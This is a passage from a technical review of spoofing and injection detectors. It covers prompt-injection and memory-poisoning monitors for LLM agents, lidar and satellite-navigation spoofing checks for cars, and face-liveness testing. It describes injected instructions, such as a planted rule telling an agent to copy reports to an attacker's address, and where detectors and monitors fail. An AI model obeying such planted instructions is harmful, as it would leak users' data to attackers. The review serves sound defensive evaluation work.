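Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two tests put the detectors in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. For false positives on the two agent benchmarks, it was 0.67, so a detector that often flagged harmless outputs on one usually did so on the other. False positives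 on ordinary text poorly predicted those on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs.

The two judges, with seven and eight billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. They were weaker against attacks that change the answer instead of triggering an action. On BIPIA, one judge caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that tampered with the answer to the user's own question. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks and tried only one wording, so they might have caught more if asked a different question.

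### How false alarms block tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gave this record a score of 1.00. If the system drops flagged outputs, the agent never receives the confirmation, and a task that involved no attack fails. A system that stops and asks a person instead makes them check a harmless message.

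Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. By this measure, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, and ProtectAI v2 69.1%. These shares are about twice the false-positive rates because each task has several outputs. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate f, the chance that a task with k outputs is blocked is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

AgentDojo's tasks had 3.5 outputs on average, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per output would block about 3.5% of the tasks. At the same rate, it would block about 18% of tasks with 20 tool calls and 63% of tasks with 100. A rate that seems low for a chatbot may therefore be far too high for an agent that works on its own for hours.

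Raising the threshold reduces the number of blocked tasks but can make the detector almost useless. In the AgentDojo attack test, PIGuard caught 73.1% of attacks at its default threshold and flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to cut false positives to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks, although its AUROC on this test was a fairly good 0.83.

The 1% threshold is uncertain because it depends on about six of the 585 harmless outputs in that test. The judge based on Meta's Llama model had an estimated detection rate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to evaluate the detector, which makes every detector look slightly better than it would in use.

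### The role of training data

PIGuard's developers have published its training data, so Liu could check it for overlap with the tests. It contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks used for the 95.1% result were in the training data. But BIPIA's creators wrote the attacks in both halves in the same way and inserted them into the same kinds of document, so the test was much easier than detecting unfamiliar kinds of attack.

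A second comparison showed that training on an attack's text gave PIGuard no advantage in detecting it inside a product record. The injections that Liu added to τ-bench came from a published set of 62, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of them as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine.

Liu found none of the agent benchmarks' attacks in the public sources of injections used to train the Horizon-Labs detector, but those sources did contain injections planted in documents and tool outputs. The detector had the best detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data.

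This explanation fits the results well, but Liu could audit the training data of only two detectors, and those two also differ in age, size and design. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed reworded attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also did well on both agent benchmarks, although its developers do not describe training it on agent data. Training on agent data seems to help, but may not be necessary.

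### Detectors with few false alarms

Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs on each agent benchmark and caught more than half of the attacks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms among 1,872 harmless outputs. These results are much better than those of most older detectors, and are good evidence that a detector can screen tool outputs without stopping the agent's work.

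These results do not yet show that most alarms would be real. Even if the 1,872 outputs were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.16%. If one output in a thousand were an attack, a detector with that rate would have a precision of at most 38%, even if it caught every attack. To find out whether most alarms would be real, an operator would need many thousands of harmless outputs from its own agent. These are fairly easy to collect by replay, which requires no attacks and no language model.

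These detectors also missed most injections of some kinds. On BIPIA, most methods did worst on injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the others in that comparison caught at most 20%. Missing a request for an unrelated poem does less damage than missing an order to send money, but such misses make a detector's overall score depend heavily on the mix of attacks in the test.

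All of these attacks were fixed texts from published benchmarks. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what the detectors would catch from an attacker who adapts to them, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. The false-positive rates are more reliable because they do not depend on the attacker, but they do depend on the data, and both benchmarks are simulations that are tidier than real web pages and long documents. Liu worked alone and used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, so an independent rerun of the published code would be worthwhile.

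### Trigger words and text format

Detectors can learn to flag prompts just for containing words that are common in injections. NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words, tests for this error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several general safety classifiers on it. Granite flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so the error is avoidable, at least on this collection.

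Some developers train the language model itself to ignore injected instructions, instead of adding a separate detector. Such models can also mistake harmless text for an attack. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested them on 61 harmless texts with words like "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Models with a defence called StruQ refused about 70% of them, including documentation on how to ignore differences in spacing when comparing files. Models with another defence, SecAlign, refused at most 6.7% of everyday texts but between 45% and 65% of texts that also used security terms.

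How a defended model treats a text can depend on the text's position as well as its wording. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested defended models on prompts with five harmless questions in a row. The later a question came, the more the models neglected it, presumably because injections in their training data tended to come near the end.

Format has a similar effect on separate detectors. AgentDojo's outputs label every value with a field name, such as "message". When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it still caught about 74% of attacks. Removing tables, badges and links from software projects' description pages cut its false-positive rate on those pages from 24.6% to 5.6%. An operator can make such changes at little expense. However, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a false-positive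 rate of 1%, so simplifying the format did not make it a suitable detector.

Further training may teach a detector to recognise the kind of text in which attacks were hidden rather than the attacks themselves. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained Prompt Guard 2 further on attacks placed in several kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles. As the detector improved at detecting attacks in Wikipedia text, its false-positive rate on such text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other kind of text. The detector had apparently learned to associate an encyclopedic style with attacks.

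### Harmless questions about security

The texts in NotInject are artificial, so Shire and Kim wanted to know how detectors handle prompts that people have written. They collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects from three public collections of chats and instructions. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts that resembled injections as closely as possible.

They summarised ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and the true-positive rate R:

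$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 1 only if a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. A low P or R lowers F1 sharply. The monitor in the earlier example of 10,000 frames has a true-positive rate of 90% and a precision of 31%, so its F1 is 0.46.

Shire and Kim's best detector, which they trained from a small language model, DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31.4% of the 872 harmless public prompts about security and 48.1% of the 600 written ones. A short list of keyword rules that caught 3.5% of attacks still flagged 23% of these 1,472 harmless prompts, which suggests that vocabulary alone accounts for many of the false positives.

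Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. The DeBERTa detector usually classified prompts with high confidence, and in one training run it gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9. No threshold achieved both an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% on the public prompts. The lowest false-positive rate at that F1 averaged 22.6%. Rescaling the scores into better-calibrated probabilities cannot help either, because it leaves the prompts in the same order.

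Reformatting increased the detector's false positives. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the same set and put them into a data record, surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that looked like a system prompt. The detector flagged 81% of the reformatted prompts overall, and 92% of those with the added opening.

The F1 score also hides the effect of the base rate, since more than half of the test prompts were attacks. Shire and Kim calculated precision for rarer attacks:

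| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision, DeBERTa | Precision, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

By Bayes' rule, an alarm from the DeBERTa detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about 75 in every row, but when one prompt in a thousand is an attack, those odds start at 1 to 999. These figures assume ordinary harmless prompts. If all the harmless prompts were like the 872 public ones, as they might be on a help desk for security staff, precision would be only about 26% even if one prompt in ten were an attack.

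An obvious remedy is to train the detector on more harmless look-alikes. Shire and Kim added 419 of them and trained their detectors again.

| False-positive rate | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The new examples were written in the same careful style as the 600 test prompts, so the detectors could learn that such text was harmless. The public prompts are more varied and often contain real instructions, such as asking the model to act as a character. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of the prompts with such phrasing, compared with 25% of the others. Examples of people calmly discussing security do little to teach a detector that an instruction can be harmless.

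The source of the prompts also affected how many the detector flagged. Before the extra training, it flagged 37% of those from LMSYS, a collection of real chats that had supplied none of its harmless training examples, compared with 18% and 5% for the two collections that had supplied some. Increasing the number of added look-alikes from 100 to 419 did not steadily improve results on public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that matched the public prompts, which seems the most promising next step and would fit Liu's findings about training data.

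Some detectors trained elsewhere by their developers did better on the public prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2%, though Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test. On AgentDojo, Liu measured 30.1% and 0.6% for the same two detectors. An operator therefore can't apply a false-positive rate measured on users' questions to tool outputs, or vice versa. The sets of 872 and 600 prompts are also stress tests, chosen for their difficulty, and Shire and Kim warn against reading the results as the false-positive rate of a service in use.

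### Recalling facts before sending a message

Agents that keep a long-term memory are vulnerable to memory poisoning, a slower form of prompt injection. An attacker hides a rule in a document, such as one to send copies of all reports to a certain address, and the agent saves it. In a later session, possibly days later, the agent retrieves the rule and sends a report to the attacker.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) stud
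ies a detector that reads only the log of the agent's tool calls. If the attacker's address is stored only in memory, the agent must recall it before sending anything there, so the detector looks for a recall followed by a send. In experiments where the agent could reach its memory only through logged calls, this sequence appeared in all 289 successful attacks that Leong counted. A classifier built on such features separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

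However, every session behind that AUROC contained an attack. Leong then ran a preregistered test, recording the design and predictions before collecting the data. In 4,160 harmless sessions, agents based on 13 models could look up stored facts, such as a deadline, and email a status report to their team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a fact before sending an email, and no others. These made up 57.6% of the sessions in which the instructions required a recall and 24.7% of those in which it was optional. Looking something up before writing about it is normal and often desirable, but it looks exactly like the attack in the log.

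Contrary to Leong's prediction, false alarms did not increase with the number of stored facts, because a single recall was enough to trigger the detector. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked their memory before sending their reports, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their reports without checking and triggered no alarms. An operator who switched models could therefore see a sharp rise in alarms without any change in attacks.

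Leong calculated that at most 3.85% of alarms would be real if one session in a hundred were an attack. The harmless tasks were built around recalling and sending, so agents with other duties might cause fewer false alarms. The detector would also miss some attacks on systems that insert memories into the prompt automatically, because the log of the agent's tool calls would show no recall. Operators can fix this by logging those insertions too.

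An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter and then checking the recipient. Leong withdrew this advice after testing it. A rule that flagged outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to other businesses, and a rule that also required the detector to flag the email still flagged 58 of them (45%). To tell the attack from ordinary work, a monitor would probably need to know who supplied the stored address, which the names and order of the tool calls do not show.

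## Road and laboratory tests of spoofed vehicle sensors

A vehicle's sensors are in one respect easier to check than an agent's memory, because physics limits what a genuine reading can be. A car can't move 50 metres sideways between two readings, and a solid obstacle should usually show up on more than one instrument. Researchers have attacked these sensors on real roads but have tested most of the detectors below only on recorded or simulated drives.

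### How false signals reach a sensor

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The light travels to an object and back, so the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds puts the object 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. An attacker's laser can add points where there is nothing (an injection attack) or overwhelm the genuine reflections so that a real object disappears (a removal attack). *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a delayed copy of a wall's reflection made the wall appear at the wrong distance.

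Radar measures distance with radio waves in much the same way, so a false echo can make an object appear in the wrong place or where there is none. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several radio signals, and imitations of those signals can lead a car off its route, as they have misled aircraft. A camera records whatever light reaches it, so an attacker can project a picture into its view. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) adds that a laser can blind a camera, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing.

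Spoofed lidar points do not always make driving software detect a false obstacle. In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues spoofed a lidar indoors and added the resulting points to recordings from roads in Sunnyvale, California (*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). None of their simple attempts created an obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, partly because the equipment produced too few points. Attack equipment has improved much since then. Researchers in 2021 assumed an attacker could add at most 200 points, but researchers added more than 1,000 in a road test published in 2025.

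### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Suppose a car compares its satellite position with the position estimated from its wheel and motion sensors ten times a second. The simplest test raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, exceeds a limit in either direction. If ordinary errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a limit of 0.6 metres gives a false-positive rate of 4.6%, or a false alarm about every two seconds. A limit of 2.5 metres removes practically all false alarms, but the test would then miss a false signal that kept the position 0.7 metres out for an hour.

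The cumulative-sum rule handles small, lasting errors better because it adds up the evidence:

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + |r(t)| - b\bigr)$$

The sum S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b is the amount of error the operator treats as ordinary. Subtracting b at every step keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't produce a negative sum that would hide a later attack.

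With b = 0.5 metres and τ = 2 metres, a sudden error of 5 metres adds 4.5 to the sum and raises an alarm at once. A steady residual of 0.7 metres adds 0.2 at each step, so the sum reaches exactly 2.0 at the tenth step and passes the threshold at the eleventh. A steady residual of 0.5 metres adds nothing, so it never raises an alarm.

For any steady residual r above b, the alarm comes at the first step n for which

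$$n\,(r-b) > \tau$$

The detection delay grows quickly as the residual shrinks toward the allowance. At ten readings a second, a residual of 1 metre takes 5 steps, or half a second, to detect, while a residual of 0.55 metres takes 41 steps, or about four seconds.

Lowering b to 0.3 metres would catch the steady 0.5-metre error, again at the eleventh step, but it would also make the monitor more sensitive to bad conditions. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the average size of an ordinary residual is 0.24 metres, so the sum usually falls back to zero. If tall buildings disturb the satellite signals and the standard deviation rises to 0.5 metres, the average becomes 0.40 metres. The sum then tends to climb even without an attack and eventually causes a false alarm. With b = 0.5, the sum would still tend to fall.

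Raising τ to 4 metres makes the monitor less likely to react to one bad reading. A single stray residual of 3 metres brings the sum to 2.5, which exceeds the lower threshold but not the higher one. The sudden 5-metre error still raises an alarm at once, but the steady 0.7-metre error now raises one at the twenty-first step instead of the eleventh.

The size of error the monitor must catch depends on the harm the error could do. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which a car may leave its lane when its estimated position is off by 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a highway. The monitor with b = 0.5 would therefore miss some errors that could take a car out of its lane, though it might still be good enough for choosing which street to turn into.

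Nagata and colleagues built a detector of this general kind for vehicles that find their position by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. An attacker's false points can spoil the match. Motion sensors and wheel counters don't depend on the surroundings, so a laser aimed at the lidar leaves them unaffected. The detector compares the two estimates of the vehicle's direction and speed and computes

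$$D = w_1 E_{\text{direction}} + w_2 E_{\text{speed}}$$

where each E measures a disagreement and the weights add up to 1. When D passes a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning, which means adding up its own measured movements. Dead reckoning gradually drifts, so the vehicle restarts lidar positioning once the attack ends.

The researchers set the detector's weights and threshold on one route and tested it on two others, with simulated attackers along the way. It caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. They give no false-positive rate, so these figures aren't enough to predict what share of alarms would be correct on roads where attacks are rare. They say that good weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. Their attack worked nearly every time on real equipment indoors, but they tested the detector only in simulation.

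### Comparing one moment with the next

Real objects move fairly smoothly, while injected points may appear from nowhere. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, used this difference to look for fake objects in lidar scans:

1. Take the points from several earlier scans and estimate how each has moved, on the assumption that neighbouring points on an object move together.
2. Shift these points to where they should be now and merge them with the new scan.
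3. Group nearby points into clusters.
4. Remove every cluster that contains at least one earlier point. If a cluster of only new points remains, raise an alarm.

For example, a car that has been ahead for two seconds leaves a cluster of old and new points, which the monitor removes, but a fake pedestrian that appears in the middle of the lane leaves only new points.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced an earlier method, 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects will move and compares the prediction with the boxes an object detector draws around them. Cho and colleagues argue that these boxes are often inaccurate for small or distant objects. They also tested CARLO, which looks for violations of physics, such as laser light that seems to pass through a solid car.

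The table gives their results for attacks with up to 200 added points. They ran 3D-TC2 with two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

| Method | False-positive rate | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2, PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2, SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
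| ADoPT | Under 10% | Over 85% | Over 85% | Over 85% |

CARLO did no better than chance here, although its developers intended it for attacks with fewer points. 3D-TC2 already caught nearly all the fake cars, so ADoPT's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better performance on small objects. In the pedestrian test, Cho and colleagues' reported improvements imply a false-positive rate of about 4.5% and a true-positive rate of about 95%.

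That false-positive rate is still far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. At ten scans a second, it would mean about 27 false alarms a minute. If the monitor waited for three alarms in a row and its errors were independent, there would be about three false alarms an hour, and the alarm would come only a fifth of a second later. In practice the errors would probably cluster, because a child who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly and may look suspicious for several scans. Combining many earlier scans helps if the lidar recorded parts of a hidden object from another angle, but not if the object was completely out of view.

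All of these scans came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and software added the fake points. The tests did not include driving a car under attack or having a car react to an alarm. Cho and colleagues estimate that processing ten earlier scans directly could take ten seconds, so they approximate the older movements.

Other detectors work on the lidar's signal, before software identifies objects in it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed such a method because checks on the output of perception software depend on reliable sensor data. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, examined the raw waveform, the rise and fall of the returning light. Nagata and colleagues call this approach effective but note that commercial lidars rarely give customers access to the waveform. A lidar manufacturer could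 therefore use the approach more easily than a company that buys finished sensors.

### Challenging the sensor's surroundings

A sensor that sends its own signal can also vary that signal unpredictably and check whether the reflection varies with it. PyCRA, a method from 2015, did this by switching off the sensor's transmission at random moments. Genuine reflections stop when the transmission stops, so any signal that still arrives must come from another source, such as an attacker or another vehicle's sensor.

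Lidar can use the same idea without going silent, by randomly changing the timing or shape of its pulses and rejecting any return that doesn't match. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) calls this probably the most appealing defence, because it is cheap and works immediately. The survey also describes watermarking, in which the sensor adds a changing pattern to its signal and checks for that pattern in the measurements.

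Several commercial lidars now vary their pulses, mainly to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that random timing blocks injection attacks that depend on predicting the scan. Pulse fingerprinting, which marks the lidar's own pulses, also weakens removal attacks. In a laboratory test of two lidars with fingerprinting, an older removal attack erased at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while a newer one erased at least 96%.

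A feature meant to prevent interference may be too weak to provide security, as the newer attack shows. Manufacturers could make the fingerprint more complex, but each measurement would then need more laser power. Eye safety limits the total power, so using more of it for authentication shortens the lidar's range. Sato and colleagues still recommend lidars with these features because they make attacks harder and more expensive.

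### Attacks on a car at 60 kilometres per hour

Sato and colleagues also tried removal attacks on a private test road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour. The attack began up to 110 metres away. The researchers then ran object-detection software on the recorded scans and counted how often it missed the pedestrian.

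The table shows the share of scans in which the software missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack at 60 kilometres per hour. The Livox lidar was tested against the older attack, and the Hesai lidar, which has pulse fingerprinting, was tested against the newer one.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack | Hesai, no attack | Hesai, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
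| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The attack on the Livox lidar hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, not counting the driver's reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less successful.

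The Hesai results are harder to interpret because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian in about half the scans with or without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect. Between 40 and 70 metres, the effect was very large. Published attack success rates therefore need to be compared with normal performance. Frequent misses also make attacks harder to detect. If the software loses half of all pedestrians at 35 metres, a pedestrian disappearing from the scans at that distance is weak evidence of an attack.

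A monitor would have to work quickly. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car covers the stretch from 70 to 20 metres in three seconds, enough time for 30 scans at ten per second. The car would travel 18 of those 50 metres during a check that needed 11 scans.

These tests measured only the attacks, so they provide no true-positive or false-positive rate for detection. Sato and colleagues believe that detection should not be hard, because their removal attacks leave a distinctive scatter of random points. They suggest measuring the disorder in the point cloud and slowing the car when the disorder is too high. That seems plausible, but rain, dust and exhaust fumes may also scatter points, and only a test would show how often they cause false alarms.

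In separate tests, driving software controlled a small vehicle on a private road at night. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under a removal attack at up to 5 kilometres per hour, it hit the car. Under an injection attack at up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist. These tests therefore show how the driving software responded only at low speeds, while the tests at 60 kilometres per hour show only what the lidar recorded.

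### Mirrors and a thermal camera

Some lidar attacks need no laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors. A mirror can reflect the lidar's light away from a real object, or towards another surface, making a phantom object appear behind the mirror. The returning light is the lidar's own, so pulse fingerprinting offers no obvious protection.

In one set of tests, a traffic cone stood 4 metres in front of the stationary car and disappeared from the scans in every mirror arrangement tested. In another, a person drove the car past mirrors in a closed car park at 8 kilometres per hour, and false points appeared in every trial. The driving software classified the largest phantom as a car with 74% confidence, so low confidence would have been a poor warning sign.

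Yahia and colleagues then let the software drive, again at 8 kilometres per hour and with a safety driver on board. In each successful attack, the car stopped for the phantom. They studied collisions only in simulation, where a car travelling at over 25 kilometres per hour braked hard and the car behind ran into it. The collision occurred in all three arrangements they list, but the result depends partly on how they programmed the following car. The road tests support the claim that mirrors can stop a car, but they don't show how often a crash would follow.

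As a countermeasure, the researchers mounted a thermal camera on the car. It records the heat that objects give off, which a mirror aimed at the lidar does not imitate. When the mirror hid the cone, the thermal image showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warm road. In the phantom car test, the image showed only ordinary ground where the lidar detected a car.

As evidence for this check, Yahia and colleagues published one picture of each attack and no true-positive or false-positive rate. The pictures show that a thermal camera can reveal a mirror under favourable conditions, but not how reliably. They tested only in clear, dry weather, and they note that hot weather reduces the contrast between objects, that thermal cameras have low resolution and that rain or dirt can cover the lens.

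Using the thermal camera to look for cool patches on the road may produce false alarms from puddles or metal plates, which would mostly just delay the car. Using it to dismiss lidar obstacles that have no heat of their own could be fatal, because a car that has stood in the shade all day may be about as warm as the road around it. It would be safer to use the camera to raise alarms than to dismiss obstacles.

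### Why sensors disagree without an attack

Cross-checks such as the thermal camera work only if the operator knows how often the sensors disagree when there is no attack. At night, a camera may miss an unlit obstacle that lidar detects easily, because lidar supplies its own light. A reflective road sign may be clearly visible to a camera but return only a few lidar points. Higgins and colleagues note that billboards and even the moon have fooled self-driving cars.

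A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a camera and a lidar disagreed would be tolerable at best by day and useless at night. Suppose each sensor misses 2% of real obstacles by day, independently of the other. They then disagree about 3.9% of real obstacles. If the camera misses 30% at night and the lidar still misses 2%, the figure rises to about 31%.

One remedy is to divide the difference between two readings by the error that the operator expects in the current conditions:

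$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. Suppose a lidar measures the distance to an obstacle as 40 metres and a camera estimates 46. If the standard deviations are 0.1 metres for the lidar and 1.5 metres for the camera, z is 4.0, which would be very unusual for unspoofed sensors with normally distributed errors. If the camera's standard deviation rises to 5 metres at night, z is only 1.2, and a 6-metre difference is not unusual.

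This adjustment reduces false alarms but makes the check weaker at night. A spoofed lidar reading that is off by 6 metres would raise an alarm by day but pass at night. The operator can recover some of the lost sensitivity by adding a sensor that works well in the dark, such as radar, or by tracking small disagreements with a cumulative sum.

The car's response to a disagreement between sensors matters as much as the threshold. Yahia and colleagues warn that a simple check could discard a real obstacle at night because the camera hasn't confirmed it. They suggest lowering the confidence in the disputed object or slowing down until later readings resolve the disagreement. A residual doesn't show which sensor is wrong, or whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so slowing down is often a better first response than choosing which sensor to trust.

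Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, proposed comparing lidar scans between neighbouring cars, reasoning that an attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle at a time. The comparison can expose both false obstacles and real ones missing from a scan. It requires a neighbour with a view of the same place and a trustworthy radio link.

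Coordinated false signals to several sensors could defeat every kind of agreement check, though Higgins and colleagues note that this often requires compromising those sensors at the same time.

### Which errors reach the brakes

A false sensor reading does no harm if later software filters it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures for cars, ground robots and drones. For each type of attack, they drew a graph showing how the error passes from the sensor through the software to the vehicle's movement, and listed the conditions it must meet at each stage. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements.

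A self-driving car's software usually detects objects in each scan, tracks them from scan to scan, predicts where they will go and then plans the car's movements. An error in one scan often ends at the tracking stage, which is designed to assume that objects persist. Under the review's rules, an error can affect an object's predicted path only if the error appears reliably and changes over time. It can cause hard braking only if the false object seems close or about to become close. Where the car combines several sensors, the false reading must also outweigh the others.

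The review describes an attack that makes a vehicle brake hard by faking a car ahead. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult in practice to place the fake car directly in front of the victim, because modern lidars and good object detectors make it hard to fake anything closer than about 5 metres. A fake car at medium distance that seems to move is a more realistic threat. The tracking software treats it as a real vehicle, the prediction software extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planning software brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

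This analysis suggests that a monitor will often have several scans to notice an attack that matters, which favours methods that combine evidence over time. But tracking can also help the attacker because it fills gaps in an object's record. A false object may therefore persist through scans in which the attack failed and a check on single scans found nothing wrong. A monitor that checks the tracked objects as well as the raw scans would be more likely to notice the false object.

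The graphs are expert judgements, not measurements, and some road tests fit them only partly. Sato and colleagues think an injected obstacle could cause hard braking even if it appeared in only a few scans. In the mirror tests, a phantom that appeared suddenly within a few metres made the car brake sharply, so the route that is difficult with a laser may be easier with a mirror. The review also leaves out cars in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such cars may have no separate list of tracked objects for a monitor to check.

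## Independent tests of face-spoofing detectors

The researchers who built the vehicle detectors above mostly chose their own test attacks, but face-spoofing detectors have had stricter, independent tests. Banks and government services let people prove their identity with a selfie, often with no employee watching, and many companies sell software that checks whether the selfie shows a live person. Two US government agencies have tested dozens of these products against attacks that the agencies chose.

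### False faces and inserted video

One way to deceive a face recognition system is to show the camera a false face, such as a printed photo, a picture on a tablet or a silicone mask. The industry calls this a presentation attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) distinguish two aims in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, the report on NIST's test. An impersonator wants to be accepted as somebody else, perhaps to get into that person's bank account, while an evader wants to avoid being recognised, perhaps at the door of a casino.

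An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a false image or video straight to the software. The industry calls this an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection.

Face-spoofing detectors can check for several signs of a fake. Paper and screens have textures that skin lacks. A photo doesn't blink, and a depth sensor can detect that it is flat. The system can also issue a challenge, much as some lidars vary their pulses, by asking the person to turn their head or by flashing coloured light from the phone's screen and checking for the reflection. Systems that ask the user to do something are called active, and those that only analyse a picture or video are called passive. A passport office that receives a photo from a shop can use only a passive system, because the person is no longer in front of the camera.

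An inserted video may contain no paper texture or tablet edge, so evidence about the device becomes more important. An app can check whether it is running on an emulator (a program that imitates a phone), whether a virtual camera is supplying the video, and whether somebody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. These checks are difficult, and Ngan and colleagues note, for example, that software on a personal device cannot readily tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

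According to *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, identity checkers widely use injection detection as a proxy for deepfake detection. Injection detection identifies how a fake entered the system, so in principle it works even when the fake looks perfect. But it does not protect against a deepfake shown on a tablet to the camera of an unmodified phone. The presentation-attack detector has to catch that.

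### The two error rates

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines one error rate for attacks and one for genuine people. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for attack type j is

$$\text{APCER}_j = \frac{\text{attacks of type } j \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of type } j}$$

and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is

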